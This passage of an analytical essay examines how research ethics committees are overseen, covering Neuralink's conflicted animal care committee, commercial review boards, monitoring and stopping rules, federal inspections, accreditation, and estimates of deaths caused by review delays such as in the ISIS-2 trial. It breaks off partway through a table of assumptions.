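By late 2022, 19 of that committee's 22 members were Neuralink employees. The chair was the executive in charge of the company's animal care programme, and several members reported to her in their ordinary jobs. One source said this discouraged them from dissenting. At least 11 members besides the chair worked directly on animal care or research. Neuralink needed successful animal trials before regulators would let it test the implant in people, and two employees said some senior staff could make millions of dollars if the company won key approvals.

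Four days after the story appeared, Neuralink published a defence, *The Role of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* (2023). It points out that university committees also consist mainly of employees, and that colleagues who understand the research can review it more thoroughly than a hired committee. Neuralink said the committee had ten voting members and seven alternates. This differs from the list Reuters saw, perhaps because the membership had changed. Two of the ten voting members were outsiders, a special education teacher and a web developer. That 20% share is about twice the average that Hansen's group found at leading research institutions.

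Neuralink's committee did stand out because the full-time employees on it owned shares in the company, as all its full-time employees do. Company policy requires members to step aside if they are named on the protocol, if a close relative is involved in the research, or if they believe some other interest prevents them from being objective, but owning shares does not automatically count as a conflict. A university scientist who approves a colleague's experiment usually gains nothing if it works, whereas every Neuralink employee on the committee stands to gain. Neuralink says this is typical of any company's committee, but experts told Reuters that members rarely have such a direct financial stake in the results.

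The two main federal authorities treat these holdings differently. NIH doesn't let committee members vote on a research sponsor's animal experiments if they receive income or stock from that sponsor. The rule covers only research that NIH funds, and Neuralink didn't want NIH's money. The Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Animal Welfare Act, said it had found no conflicts of interest on Neuralink's committee. Former officials told Reuters that the department rarely objects unless members vote on experiments they are running themselves.

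The evidence that these conflicts hurt animals is weaker than the evidence that they existed. Three people familiar with the committee's decisions told Reuters that it had let the company speed up experiments, as Musk wanted. In 2021, staff put implants of the wrong size into 25 of 60 pigs. Reuters' *Regulator says found no animal welfare breaches at Musk firm beyond 2019* counts four experiments, on 86 pigs and two monkeys, whose results were weakened by human error. Researchers had to repeat them, which killed more animals. An independent committee might not have foreseen the sizing error, but it could have insisted on a slower schedule. The Department of Agriculture found no breaches of animal welfare rules apart from the 2019 incident. The FDA later found "objectionable conditions or practices" at the company's animal laboratory, according to Silicon UK's *Musk’s Neuralink Animal Lab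 Cited For ‘Objectionable Conditions’*.

Neuralink's freedom to change committees may have mattered more than who sat on the new one. The university's committee had made the company change its experiments, and within about a year the company no longer had to answer to it. Any committee has a reason not to annoy an experimenter who can replace it. Neuralink makes a similar criticism of hired committees, saying they may approve a client's protocols to win repeat business.

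### Boards that charge for reviews

Independent review boards, which charge fees, now review a large part of American drug research. According to GAO, they reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards (42%). The pandemic may have exaggerated the change at the end of that period, since it restricted research at universities and hospitals. Over the same years, private equity firms bought many of the independent boards and merged them. Two of the resulting companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or about 44% of all the investigational drug research in GAO's data.

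Drug companies like independent boards partly because they are fast. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Independent boards can be faster without being careless, because they can pay their members and meet several times a week. University boards rely mostly on volunteers with other jobs, and they sometimes try to improve a study's design as well as its safety.

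Commercial boards may favor approval because a client who dislikes a decision can take its next study elsewhere. Three of the experts GAO interviewed thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study quickly to satisfy a client. Almost all of Klitzman's interviewees thought commercial boards had a financial conflict of interest, and one remembered hearing that a design wouldn't get past the university's board "but the private IRBs will accept it". That remark is hearsay, and the interviewees' own boards can lose work to commercial ones. University boards can have the same motive. One interviewee told Klitzman that quick reviews benefit the institution because drug companies then send it more research.

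Defenders of commercial boards reply that the boards keep business separate from review. Five of the independent boards in GAO's sample bar people who run the company's business operations from serving, and GAO lists a ban on members owning shares in the company among such boards' safeguards. Either rule would have excluded some or all of the employees on Neuralink's committee. One expert told GAO that staff at boards owned by private equity were well trained and well resourced. Members of commercial boards are also less likely to be reviewing their friends' work, and Klitzman's co-chair thought a regional board with no personal ties to investigators might be stricter than hers.

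The best-known evidence against commercial boards is GAO's undercover test of 2009, in which one of three boards approved a made-up device. With so few boards, the result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. GAO did not report sending the protocol to any university board, so the test can't show that commercial boards are worse. In the same investigation, GAO registered a made-up review board with the federal health department, and the department accepted it. Officials said they didn't check whether the information in registrations was true, so a fraudster could have registered a fake board and used it to approve a fake device.

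GAO's 2023 report could not settle whether commercial or university boards protect people better, because it had no validated measure of protection. A larger test could compare them by giving both kinds of board the same protocols with planted faults. The comparison is more urgent because the market is so concentrated that a flawed practice at either of the two big companies could affect a large share of American drug trials.

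### When a board protects its institution

Many researchers make the opposite complaint, that boards obstruct harmless studies to keep their institutions out of trouble. The law professor Carl Schneider argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that boards do more harm than good, because they delay and distort useful research and prevent little harm. The sociologist Sarah Babb offers a historical explanation in *Regulating Human Research* (2020). Around 2000, federal regulators suspended research at several prominent institutions, and universities responded by hiring compliance staff. Review had relied on the judgement of academic volunteers, but it came to focus more on proving compliance with the rules.

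A board has good reason to be defensive, because its institution may face a lawsuit, bad publicity or a suspension of its research if a study it approved injures someone. When a board blocks a study that would have led to a better treatment, the patients who would have benefited never find out. The officials in Bremen faced the opposite pressure, because the researcher they refused could sue.

Fear of liability affects how institutions choose a review board. Experts and boards told GAO that more institutions became willing to hand reviews to independent boards after federal officials made clear that institutions would not be liable for an outside board's violations. This does not show that liability makes boards too strict.

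One of Klitzman's interviewees gave a more direct example. Health policy researchers at a university wanted to use employees' health records to check whether lower-paid staff had the same access to care as higher-paid staff. The president and administration blocked the study, citing confidentiality. Health records do need protection, but the interviewee thought the university had a conflict of interest, because it was deciding whether to allow a study that might have found unequal access among its own employees.

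Government agencies can have the same conflict. *Institutional review board challenges* discusses a committee at the Massachusetts health department that helps protect data from the state's cancer registry. If researchers use the data to study environmental toxins, their results might oblige the department to act, so the department has an interest in whether the study happens. The article proposes that an independent board review such studies.

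Other complaints are about boards' attitudes. In *Institutional community engagement leader perspectives on supporting ethical community-engaged research* (2025), several interviewees who support research done jointly with community groups thought their boards looked down on it. One said her protocols were much longer than other people's because she had to explain her methods each time. These are the interviewees' own accounts, and a board might reasonably ask for more detail about a method it doesn't know.

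The National Academies describe an older survey with more mixed results. Boards often modified consent forms, but without making them significantly more readable or complete. Even so, 69% of biomedical researchers agreed that review had improved the quality of research at their institution at least to some extent, as did 78% of the biomedical scientists on the boards and 62% of the board members from the behavioural and social sciences. These figures are hard to reconcile with Schneider's view that boards do more harm than good, but the survey predates the compliance departments that Babb describes, and researchers might be less positive today.

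A hospital's board that cares only about the hospital's interests can be too lenient with one study and too strict with another. It might approve a drug company's trial that could injure a patient, but reject a student's interviews with nurses about staff shortages, which would not hurt the nurses but might embarrass the hospital.

| | Drug trial | Interviews with nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the hospital | $500,000 | $0 |
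| Chance of a costly problem | 1% | 2% |
| Cost if it happens | $10 million | $1 million |
| Expected gain or loss for the hospital | +$400,000 | −$20,000 |
| Chance of injuring a participant | 1% | 0% |

The board would approve the trial and block the interviews. A patient advocate who heard about the trial might conclude that industry had captured the board, while the student would complain about timid bureaucrats, but both decisions would put the hospital first. The board would probably also insist on a long consent form for the trial, since the form could help the hospital in court. A board's strictness about paperwork therefore doesn't prove that it is independent. Members may act this way without being cynical, because they hear more often from the hospital's lawyers and research office than from anyone who speaks for patients.

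Ceci, Peters and Plotkin found that boards refused politically sensitive proposals more often than others, which supports part of this account. The boards may have wanted to spare the university a controversy, though the members' own politics could also explain the refusals. Researchers could test the other part of the account with the same method, by sending boards protocols that differ only in how much money the study would bring in.

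Federal rules keep members with conflicts of interest from voting, but GAO found that the rules do not require boards to manage the institution's own conflicts. Ten of the 11 boards in GAO's sample had adopted procedures for managing them anyway. Recusal doesn't solve the problem when nearly every member works for the institution, so a study that could enrich or embarrass it is better sent to an outside board, preferably one the institution did not choose.

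## What happens after a study is approved

Once a study starts, even a board with no conflict of interest depends mostly on what the researchers tell it.

### Renewals and amendments

US boards that review research on people must usually re-review riskier studies at least once a year while researchers are still treating or testing participants. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule dropped this requirement for most low-risk studies. Animal care committees must fully review each project again at least every three years. The Department of Agriculture also required yearly reviews until 2021, when it switched to the three-year interval.

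Committees sometimes miss these deadlines. *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, by Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen, analysed audits of animal research at about 75 US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. Yearly review was still required at the time.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols audited | 1,347 | 1,286 | 1,147 | 1,067 | 982 |
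| Reviews that lapsed | 75 (5.6%) | 53 (4.1%) | 23 (2.0%) | 46 (4.3%) | 27 (2.7%) |
| Lapses in which research continued | Not recorded | 25 | 6 | 12 | 2 |

From 2012 to 2015, researchers continued their work during 45 of the 149 lapses (30%). Most facilities had no lapses. Each year, about 14% of facilities had lapse rates above 10%, and four facilities did so in at least three of the five years. Facilities that used a university's committee did about as well as those with their own.

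The department sent each facility its own figures alongside the national average, and Tsan and colleagues think this may partly explain the improvement. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they had no comparison group, and two of the three researchers worked in the department's oversight office. The figures also measure only whether committees renewed studies on time, not how carefully they read them.

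Researchers who want to change an approved experiment must ask for an amendment, and a small change rarely reaches the full committee. In COGR's *Survey Report on Institutional Administrative Requirements for Animal Research* (2018), 93% of the 94 institutions that replied let staff or a veterinarian handle small changes. COGR, an association of research universities that wants less paperwork, surveyed administrators. Its case for these shortcuts is reasonable, since swapping one approved anaesthetic for another doesn't need review by a committee of 23 people. But one institution had stopped letting a veterinarian clear amendments because researchers were using the process to get last-minute approval.

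Small changes can also add up. Suppose the team with the rabbit experiment adds 10% more rabbits, later keeps them alone for an extra week, and then switches to a weaker painkiller. Each change might pass easily, yet nobody would have compared the experiment's benefit with the combined harm of all three. Renewals are a chance to make that comparison. Forty-seven percent of COGR's institutions had dropped yearly renewals where the law didn't require them. Some of the others kept them to track animal numbers and small changes, and a few doubted that amendments gave an accurate picture of the current experiment.

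### Monitoring visits

Committee members can learn more by visiting in person. Animal care committees must inspect all of their institution's animal facilities at least once every six months, according to NIH's *OLAW Semiannual Checklist* (2026). However, inspectors may find clean cages and working ventilation without seeing any experiment. To inspect facilities for species not covered by the Animal Welfare Act, 45% of the institutions in COGR's survey sent consultants, such as safety or maintenance staff, instead of committee members. One institution that refused to do this said safety staff aren't trained to recognise pain.

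Some institutions go further and check individual experiments against their protocols, which is post-approval monitoring in the full sense. Monitoring by the University of California, Davis, detected the incident at Neuralink in 2019. Tsan and colleagues say that considerable evidence links such monitoring to better compliance, but that it takes a lot of labour and money. They suggest concentrating it on facilities with poor records. It is still new in some places. Penn State's *Office for Research Protections Announcements* (2026) describes a pilot of such checks with ten animal research groups in spring 2026.

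In 2005 and 2014, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general audited how the department oversees animal laboratories, and both times found that some committees were not monitoring experiments adequately. According to the 2014 audit, inspectors had cited 531 facilities for 1,379 violations related to their committees over three years. These violations range from a poorly documented search for alternatives to an experiment that nobody approved, so the total is a poor measure of how much animals suffered.

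Boards for human research may send someone to observe a study or watch researchers obtain consent. They could also ask the participants, who would know if the consent form had misled them. Only one of the 11 boards in GAO's sample reported surveying participants, and it did not survey those at other institutions' sites. Boards often lack contact details for participants at those sites, which is a disadvantage of using one board for many sites.

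### Reports of harm, and suspension

Between reviews, committees hear about harm mainly from the researchers whose experiment caused it. If the US health department supports a study on people, the institution must also tell the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) about unanticipated problems, serious or continuing breaches of the rules, and suspensions. According to OHRP's *DCO Activity Data*, the office received 967 reports in the 2025 fiscal year, including follow-ups to earlier ones. Its staff aim to read each report within two business days, in case participants need immediate protection.

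In animal research, NIH's *Notice on Update to Guidance on Prompt Reporting to OLAW* (2026) lists what institutions must report, including unapproved experiments, significant changes without approval, and failures to monitor animals after surgery. NIH describes the system as one of "self-evaluation, self-monitoring, and self-reporting". It rarely takes action against a grant, because institutions can usually fix the problem themselves and the law gives them a reasonable chance to do so first.

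Institutions don't normally have to report injuries and deaths that fall within what the approved protocol described, although they may still have to report an unexpected rise. This gives researchers a reason to overestimate harm in their protocols. If the protocol for the rabbit experiment predicts that one rabbit in 20 will die and five die, the institution probably has to report it, but it probably wouldn't have to if the protocol had predicted five. A committee that weighed harm against benefit would be harder on a protocol that predicted more deaths, but American animal committees don't have to weigh the two.

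An animal care committee can suspend an experiment only at a meeting attended by a majority of its members, and only if a majority of those present vote for it. The institution's responsible official must then review the reasons with the committee, correct the problem and report to NIH. A board for human research can also suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

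Federal officials can stop many studies at an institution after a problem in one. In 2021 OHRP learned that a participant in a trial at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. According to a STAT article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, investigators found problems throughout the institute, including failures in how its board reviewed research. OHRP halted all clinical research there funded by the federal health department. The former head of OHRP's compliance division said the case took up 60–70% of her staff's time. An office of that size can perhaps handle only one such investigation at a time.

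### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Large drug trials have a better way to detect harm. In many trials neither the doctors nor the patients know who is taking the drug, so a doctor who sees an injury can't tell whether the drug caused it. A data and safety monitoring board can, because it looks at the results for each treatment group while the trial is running. The board is a small group of doctors and statisticians, independent of the research team and separate from the ethics board. Before the trial starts, they agree when they will look at the results and which results would lead them to recommend stopping.

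They fix these stopping rules in advance for two reasons. After seeing a few injuries, people who want a trial to succeed can always find an innocent explanation for them. And someone who checks the data often enough without a set threshold will eventually see an alarming pattern that is only due to chance.

Suppose 200 volunteers take the experimental painkiller, 50 of them each month. The researchers expect it to cause a liver reaction in 2% of people, and they would consider 10% unacceptable. The monitoring board decides to halt the trial if at least four of the first 50 volunteers have a reaction, or at least six of the first 100.

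| Check | Halt at | Chance of reaching the threshold if the true rate is 2% | Chance if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 volunteers | 4 reactions | 1.8% | 75% |
| After 100 volunteers | 6 reactions | 1.5% | 94% |

If the drug is as safe as the researchers expect, the two checks together have at most about a 3% chance of halting the trial by mistake. If the drug actually injures 10% of the people who take it, the board will probably stop the trial after the first month, when about six people have been injured. An ethics board that waited for the annual form would learn of the problem after all 200 volunteers had taken the drug and about 20 had been injured. In practice the ethics board would receive some reports of serious reactions earlier, but each might look like bad luck on its own, and nobody would have decided in advance how many were too many.

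Pfizer stopped a trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib in December 2006 on its monitoring board's advice. Of about 15,000 patients, 82 had died in the group taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. If the drug had no effect on deaths, chance would produce a gap at least this large against it in only about one trial in 200. No single death would have pointed to the drug, because people with heart disease often die during long trials.

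Monitoring boards have limits too. The company that runs a trial usually appoints and pays the board's members and can reject their advice. Many smaller trials have no such board. A stopping rule only works for harms that someone thought to measure and that are common enough to occur during the trial. If the painkiller caused a fatal reaction in one person in 1,000, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 200 volunteers had it.

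Animal protocols often contain a simpler version, called a humane endpoint. For example, researchers might have to kill an animal painlessly once it loses 20% of its body weight. This protects each animal from the worst suffering, but it doesn't halt the experiment if most of the animals reach that point. A committee could easily add a rule that halts the experiment in that case.

### Comparing the forecast with the result

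Article 39 of the European directive requires the authority to assess some animal experiments again after they finish. This retrospective assessment is compulsory for projects that use primates or include severe procedures. For other projects, the authority decides at approval whether to require one, and it can exempt those with only mild or non-recovery procedures. The authority considers whether the project achieved its objectives, how many animals it harmed and how badly, and any lessons for replacing animals, using fewer or hurting them less. Since 2021, member states have had to add the results to the published lay summary within six months.

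The authority works from documents that the researchers supply, and it may be judging its own earlier decision. "Achieved its objectives" is also an easier standard to meet than benefit to patients, since the rabbit experiment would meet its objective by showing clearly that the painkiller doesn't work. Pound and Nicol judged experiments partly by what later happened to patients, and few of the experiments passed.

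An assessment comes too late to help the animals in the experiment, so it is mostly useful for improving later forecasts. If a committee had accepted 50 applicants' ratings of "moderate" suffering and 15 of those experiments turned out severe, it would know to question the next such rating. The directive doesn't require anyone to add up the results this way, and a committee that reads each assessment separately may never notice that it usually underestimates suffering.

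The United States has no equivalent, and its regulators don't collect some of the basic figures they would need for one. Animal care committees report yearly to NIH on matters like changes in membership, inspection dates and any minority views, but they don't have to report how many animals were used. In September 2026 NIH asked institutions whether they could report yearly totals by species and pain category, with replies due by December 21 (NIH's *Request for Information on Feasibility of Annual Reporting of Live Vertebrate Animal* (2026)).

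### Who checks the committees

Two US agencies, OHRP and the FDA, oversee about 2,300 boards that review human research, which belong to about 1,800 organisations. GAO reported in 2023 that OHRP aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would need about 400 years to visit every organisation it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year from 2010 to 2021, though the pandemic cut the number to 20 in 2021.

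| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed, fiscal years 2010–2021 | 1,599 | 88 |
| Share that were routine | 92% | 33% |
| Studies examined per visit | Up to 3 | 30–50 |
| Observes a board meeting | Not part of the standard visit | Yes, one or two |
| Main result | Violations serious enough for official action in 4% | Breaches by the board in 42% |

The tenfold gap between OHRP and the FDA in the last row is a poor measure of how well each finds problems, because the FDA's 4% leaves out lesser faults and OHRP mostly inspected places where someone had already alleged a breach. But OHRP also found breaches by the board in 52% of its 29 routine inspections, which suggests that a thorough visit to an ordinary board often turns up faults. Many faults were clerical. The FDA's warning and restriction letters most often cited poor minutes and missing written procedures.

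Neither agency punished boards often. The FDA restricted the work of eight boards in those 12 years, and OHRP restricted none. In 2025 all ten warning letters from the FDA's programme for monitoring research went to individual investigators, according to HLC's *FDA BIMO inspection trends*.

The agencies choose which boards to inspect partly by how many studies each one reviews, but those numbers are unreliable, and OHRP doesn't verify them. GAO found 96 organisations that had entered the same total for each of their boards, 301 boards in all. One organisation had added up the studies at its eight boards and entered the sum for every board, so it appeared to review eight times as much research as it did.

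Investigations can also take years. From 2004 to 2009, a trial called SUPPORT assigned premature babies to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within the accepted range. Babies on less oxygen had less eye disease but died more often. OHRP began investigating the lead site in 2011 and concluded in 2013 that the consent forms had not described these risks adequately. It then suspended enforcement until it could write guidance on which risks count as foreseeable. It was still working on the final guidance in January 2023.

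The FDA has since calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 visits a year, about three times as many as it makes now. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years, according to GAO's update on its recommendations. This makes sense because independent boards review about half of the research the FDA regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect in 2023 and 2024.

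### Accreditation

Private accreditors do some of the checking that inspectors don't. About 200 US organisations have accreditation from AAHRPP, the only active accreditor of programmes that protect human research subjects. Applicants assess themselves against its standards, and then a team of peers visits to read policies and interview staff. The initial fee ranges from about $13,000 to $91,000. Some of the experts GAO consulted called accreditation the hallmark of quality, while others objected that the visitors don't audit board meetings or decisions. Federal officials said there was no evidence that it improves boards. Even so, OHRP considers accreditation status, among other things, when it chooses institutions for routine inspection.

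Animal laboratories have a similar accreditor, AAALAC International. Goodman, Chandna and Borch (2015) compared two years of Animal Welfare Act citations at accredited and unaccredited facilities. After adjusting for the number of animals, they found that accredited facilities had significantly more violations on average, including more violations involving veterinary care and staff qualifications. They concluded that accreditation does not improve compliance.

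Goodman and Chandna worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, as they had when they helped write Hansen's study of committee membership. Government inspectors issued the citations, which limits how far Goodman and Chandna's views could have affected the counts, but they chose the comparison. Defenders of accreditation can reply that accredited facilities tend to do more complicated work, such as surgery on primates, which gives inspectors more to find. Adjusting for animal numbers doesn't remove that difference, particularly since the Act doesn't cover most laboratory mice and rats. Some institutions may also have sought accreditation because they had problems. The study therefore can't show that accreditation makes facilities worse, or even that it fails to help, but it does show that regulators shouldn't treat a certificate as a substitute for an inspection. A better study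 would follow the same facilities before and after accreditation.

### American oversight since 2025

Federal oversight of human research has shrunk since GAO called for more of it. In the spring of 2025, the government disbanded the expert committee that had advised the health department on protecting research subjects since 2003. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the committee's recent work included guidance on AI in research with people. In October 2023, the committee had also responded to GAO's report by recommending ways to measure how well boards work. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, says OHRP was down to about 10 staff, from about 40 at full strength.

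OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost her job in July 2025 after six months. In an interview for *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025), she described two plans directly relevant to the gaps GAO found. NIH had verbally agreed to pay for routine audits of the research it funds, but the official responsible retired and the plan stopped. The Department of Veterans Affairs had agreed to fund a coordinator who would test parts of the Common Rule, if possible in randomised trials. Klote wanted to know, for instance, whether the single-board requirement works. She said nobody had collected data on it. She also wanted to deregulate, so she wasn't simply defending her rules.

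OHRP's figures are consistent with a loss of capacity. It had 10 open compliance cases in the first quarter of the 2025 fiscal year and two in the last. Over the same year, quarterly complaints about research on people rose from 25 to 40. In the first quarter of 2026, the office received 47 complaints and had three open cases. OHRP can resolve a complaint without opening a case, so the case counts may miss some of its work on these complaints.

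Oversight of animal research may also change soon. OLAW, the office that oversees animal care committees, is part of NIH, which funds much of the research those committees review. The President's 2027 budget proposes an Office of Animal Research Protections outside NIH, next to OHRP (Cobb, 2026, *New Animal Research Oversight Office Proposed in President’s FY2027 Budget*). The move could reduce NIH's conflict of interest, but OLAW already does similar work, and FASEB, a federation of biology societies, has asked what gap the new office would fill. HHS is also considering revising the Common Rule to exempt more research on people. If it does, some studies could lose both initial review and follow-up.

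## Whether review prevents harm, and what it costs

Inspectors and accreditors mostly check whether boards follow their rules, and following the rules may or may not make anyone safer. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the empirical research on American boards and found 43 studies, none of which measured how well boards protect people.

Later work has not filled the gap. Nicholls and colleagues searched more widely, but only seven of the studies they found looked at research participants. One of the few long-term studies traced the projects that a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978. Researchers had completed 43% of them and abandoned 20%, but these figures don't show whether the projects hurt anyone.

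In 2023 GAO recommended that the health department convene experts on how to measure boards' effectiveness and adopt their ideas where appropriate. GAO has since closed this recommendation as "implemented" because the meetings took place, although it notes that the department adopted no new measure. SACHRP (2023), the department's advisory committee on research participants until the government disbanded it, recommended more money for inspections, peer review and training, but acknowledged that these are only proxies for effectiveness.

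Speakers at a public meeting the next year, summarised in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), discussed four options: checks on studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of boards' discussions. The moderator, the NIH bioethicist Holly Taylor, said nobody yet knew how to compare boards' performance. The accreditor AAHRPP presented a survey in which 73% of respondents from accredited organisations thought accreditation had strengthened protection. But only 41% of the administrators AAHRPP approached replied, and their organisations had paid for accreditation.

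When the government revised the Common Rule, it considered creating a national database of adverse events, which are harmful medical events that happen to participants during a study. GAO reports that OHRP officials hoped to use it to compare boards. Many commenters objected that the studies varied too much to support general conclusions, and the final rule left the database out. The objection has some force, because a board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires, but researchers can't adjust for that difference without data on the deaths.

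### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nearly every American drug trial has a review board's approval, so there is no group of similar trials without approval to compare them with. Trials also have other safeguards, which make it hard to isolate the board's effect.

Whether participants come to harm also depends on luck. Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at the commercial company Advarra, told the 2024 meeting that some participants will be harmed however good the review was, and that a careless board may approve a dangerous study that happens to injure nobody. He would rather ask whether the information available to the board justified its decision.

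Deaths and serious injuries are also rare. Suppose that research kills one participant in 10,000 under full review and two in 10,000 under lighter review. Lighter review would then mean 100 more deaths per million participants, but an experiment would need about 235,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would include about 12 times as many people as the trials behind 50 new treatments that the FDA's drug centre approved in 2021, which had about 38,000 participants according to GAO.

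### Before and after compulsory review

Research on people is probably less abusive than it was before review became compulsory. A board today seems very unlikely to approve a plan to leave hundreds of men with untreated syphilis. SACHRP thinks such abuses have at least become less common, but it calls the evidence anecdotal and is unsure how much credit boards deserve. Over the same period, researchers learned more about ethics and medicine became more open. The scandals presumably also changed what doctors thought acceptable.

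The Tuskegee study also shows that having a committee is not enough to prevent harm. In 1969, three years before the press exposed the study, a panel of doctors convened by the government considered whether to end it and advised continuing.

Injury rates in modern trials are reassuring but have the same ambiguity. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (2015) pooled 394 early drug trials run by Pfizer on about 11,000 healthy volunteers. About 0.3% had a serious adverse event and none died, though the true risk of death could still be as high as one in 3,700. The trials had ethics approval, but their good record could be due to the boards, the company's own caution or the volunteers' good health.

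### Deaths in studies that boards approved

Fatal cases show in more detail what boards miss. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who controlled a rare metabolic disorder with diet and drugs, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. In September 1999 doctors infused him with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he died four days later.

The reviewers knew that the virus could harm the liver. An early version of the consent form mentioned that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus, but the version Gelsinger signed did not. Earlier patients in the trial had suffered liver reactions, and the FDA found that the researchers had not followed the protocol's rule for halting the trial. The government later alleged that reports to the boards overseeing the trial had misrepresented the results. The university settled without admitting wrongdoing.

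Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins in 2001. She inhaled the drug hexamethonium, developed severe lung damage and died about a month later. The review board had the researcher's account of a few small studies in which people had inhaled the drug, but it did not have older papers linking the drug to lung damage, which federal investigators said a routine search would have found. The first volunteer in the study had developed a cough, but the researcher had not told the board before Roche took the drug.

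*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a GAO testimony to Congress, describes a third death, in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug in 2002. A 47-year-old man had fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure for 22 days under the researchers' care before his heart stopped. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants knew about them. The lead researcher had repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no US medical licence.

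The Texas board did worst by Gelinas's standard, because it only needed to read the label. The Johns Hopkins board could have found the crucial evidence in a library. The boards in the Gelsinger case are harder to judge, because the most important warnings appeared after they had approved the trial and, if the government was right, were not reported to them accurately. In all three trials, someone on the research team saw signs of trouble, but the work continued. An independent person with the power to stop each trial might have prevented the deaths, even if the first review had been no better.

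We can't estimate how often boards fail from three deaths. The deaths became known because the boards failed, but when a board stops a dangerous study, no one is harmed and the case usually gets no publicity.

### Evidence on animal welfare

The evidence for animal care committees is even thinner. American laboratories reported using about 2.15 million animals covered by the Animal Welfare Act in 1985, the year committees became compulsory, and about 780,000 in 2018. This fall is weak evidence that committees work, because the Act leaves out most laboratory mice and rats, and many scientists switched to those species. In Britain, where the figures include mice, the number of procedures rose from about 2.7 million in 1999, when laboratories had to set up ethical review, to about 4.1 million in 2013, largely because scientists bred more genetically altered mice. Committees probably did little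 to cause either trend, and neither country's count measures how much pain the animals felt.

The Swedish committees' requests for better housing and different methods of killing are more relevant, because such changes can reduce suffering. But the study of those requests relied on meeting minutes, so it can't show how much the animals benefited. Committee approval also doesn't prevent laboratory errors, such as when Neuralink put implants of the wrong size into 25 pigs.

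A committee's effect on animals should be easier to measure than its effect on people, because pain in animal experiments is much more common than death in drug trials. If 30% of animals suffered more than mild pain under one form of review and 20% under another, about 290 animals in each group would be enough to detect the difference. In practice a study would need more, because animals in the same experiment tend to have similar outcomes. Observers could score the animals' pain without knowing which form of review each experiment had received.

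### Staff time, delay and abandoned studies

Review takes time and money even when it changes nothing. Committee members and researchers spend thousands of hours on it, and scattered estimates put researchers' compliance costs as high as 15% of a project's budget.

Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. The committee had them for 45 days and the researchers, who were presumably making changes, had them for 32. Individual trials can have far longer averages. Joshua Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a large multi-site study with a median of 216 days between the first planning call and a central board's approval, though that presumably includes the time researchers spent preparing their application. He also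 cites a pilot called Real-Time IRB that cut review from 63 days to 18.8, so at least some of the delay is avoidable.

Pearce was replying to Min-Fu Tsan, who had studied lapsed reviews at veterans' hospitals. According to Pearce, Tsan argued that the single-board rule had dealt with the problem of multiple reviews and that there was no evidence that boards delay trials. Pearce's argument is stronger, because he cites several studies in which single-board review created new burdens, and the pilot is direct evidence of delay.

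Pearce's larger claim, that ethics review causes far more deaths than it prevents, is much less well supported. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026), the original commentary, relies heavily on evidence about drug regulators. One study found that orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, reached China a median of 1,004 days after the United States. Another examined a 1962 American law that required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Most of these delays would remain even if review boards approved every trial overnight. Pearce also points to the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines, but he attributes much of that speed to governments paying for manufacturing in advance and running the steps in parallel.

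Nobody knows how many studies researchers abandon because of review. The British follow-up counted only projects that already had approval, so review can't have kept them from starting. In an article on the drawbacks of review, Simon Whitney, an American doctor and lawyer, complains about delays to SUPPORT, the trial of oxygen levels in premature babies. The deaths in the trial led American paediatricians to recommend higher oxygen levels, so an earlier answer would probably have saved some babies. Whitney also mentions a delayed programme to reduce infections in intensive care, but the federal regulator, OHRP, caused that delay, rather than a review committee.

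### How many lives delay costs

In 2011 Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider published a method for estimating the deaths that delay causes. They applied it to ISIS-2, a trial that tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on heart attack patients between 1985 and 1987. British doctors could get consent by mentioning that the patient would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States 400.

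The calculation starts with the 760,000 Americans hospitalized with heart attacks in 1987. About 31% of them were suitable for the treatment, or 235,600 a year (19,633 a month). Treatment prevented about 5.55 deaths per 100 patients. Doctors used it on at most 1% of suitable patients before the trial and on 76% a decade later, a rise of 75 percentage points.

The delay comes from recruitment. ISIS-2 enrolled 17,200 patients in 33.5 months, or about 513 a month. American hospitals contributed 12 of those and British ones 177. If the Americans had matched the British, the trial would have enrolled 678 a month and finished in 25.4 months, about eight months sooner. The estimate is therefore:

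19,633 patients × 0.0555 × 8 months × 0.75 ≈ 6,538 deaths

Using the final rate of use makes sense if the delay pushed back every stage of the treatment's adoption by eight months. The other assumptions are easier to dispute.

| Assumption | Estimated American deaths |
|---|---|
| As published | 6,500 |
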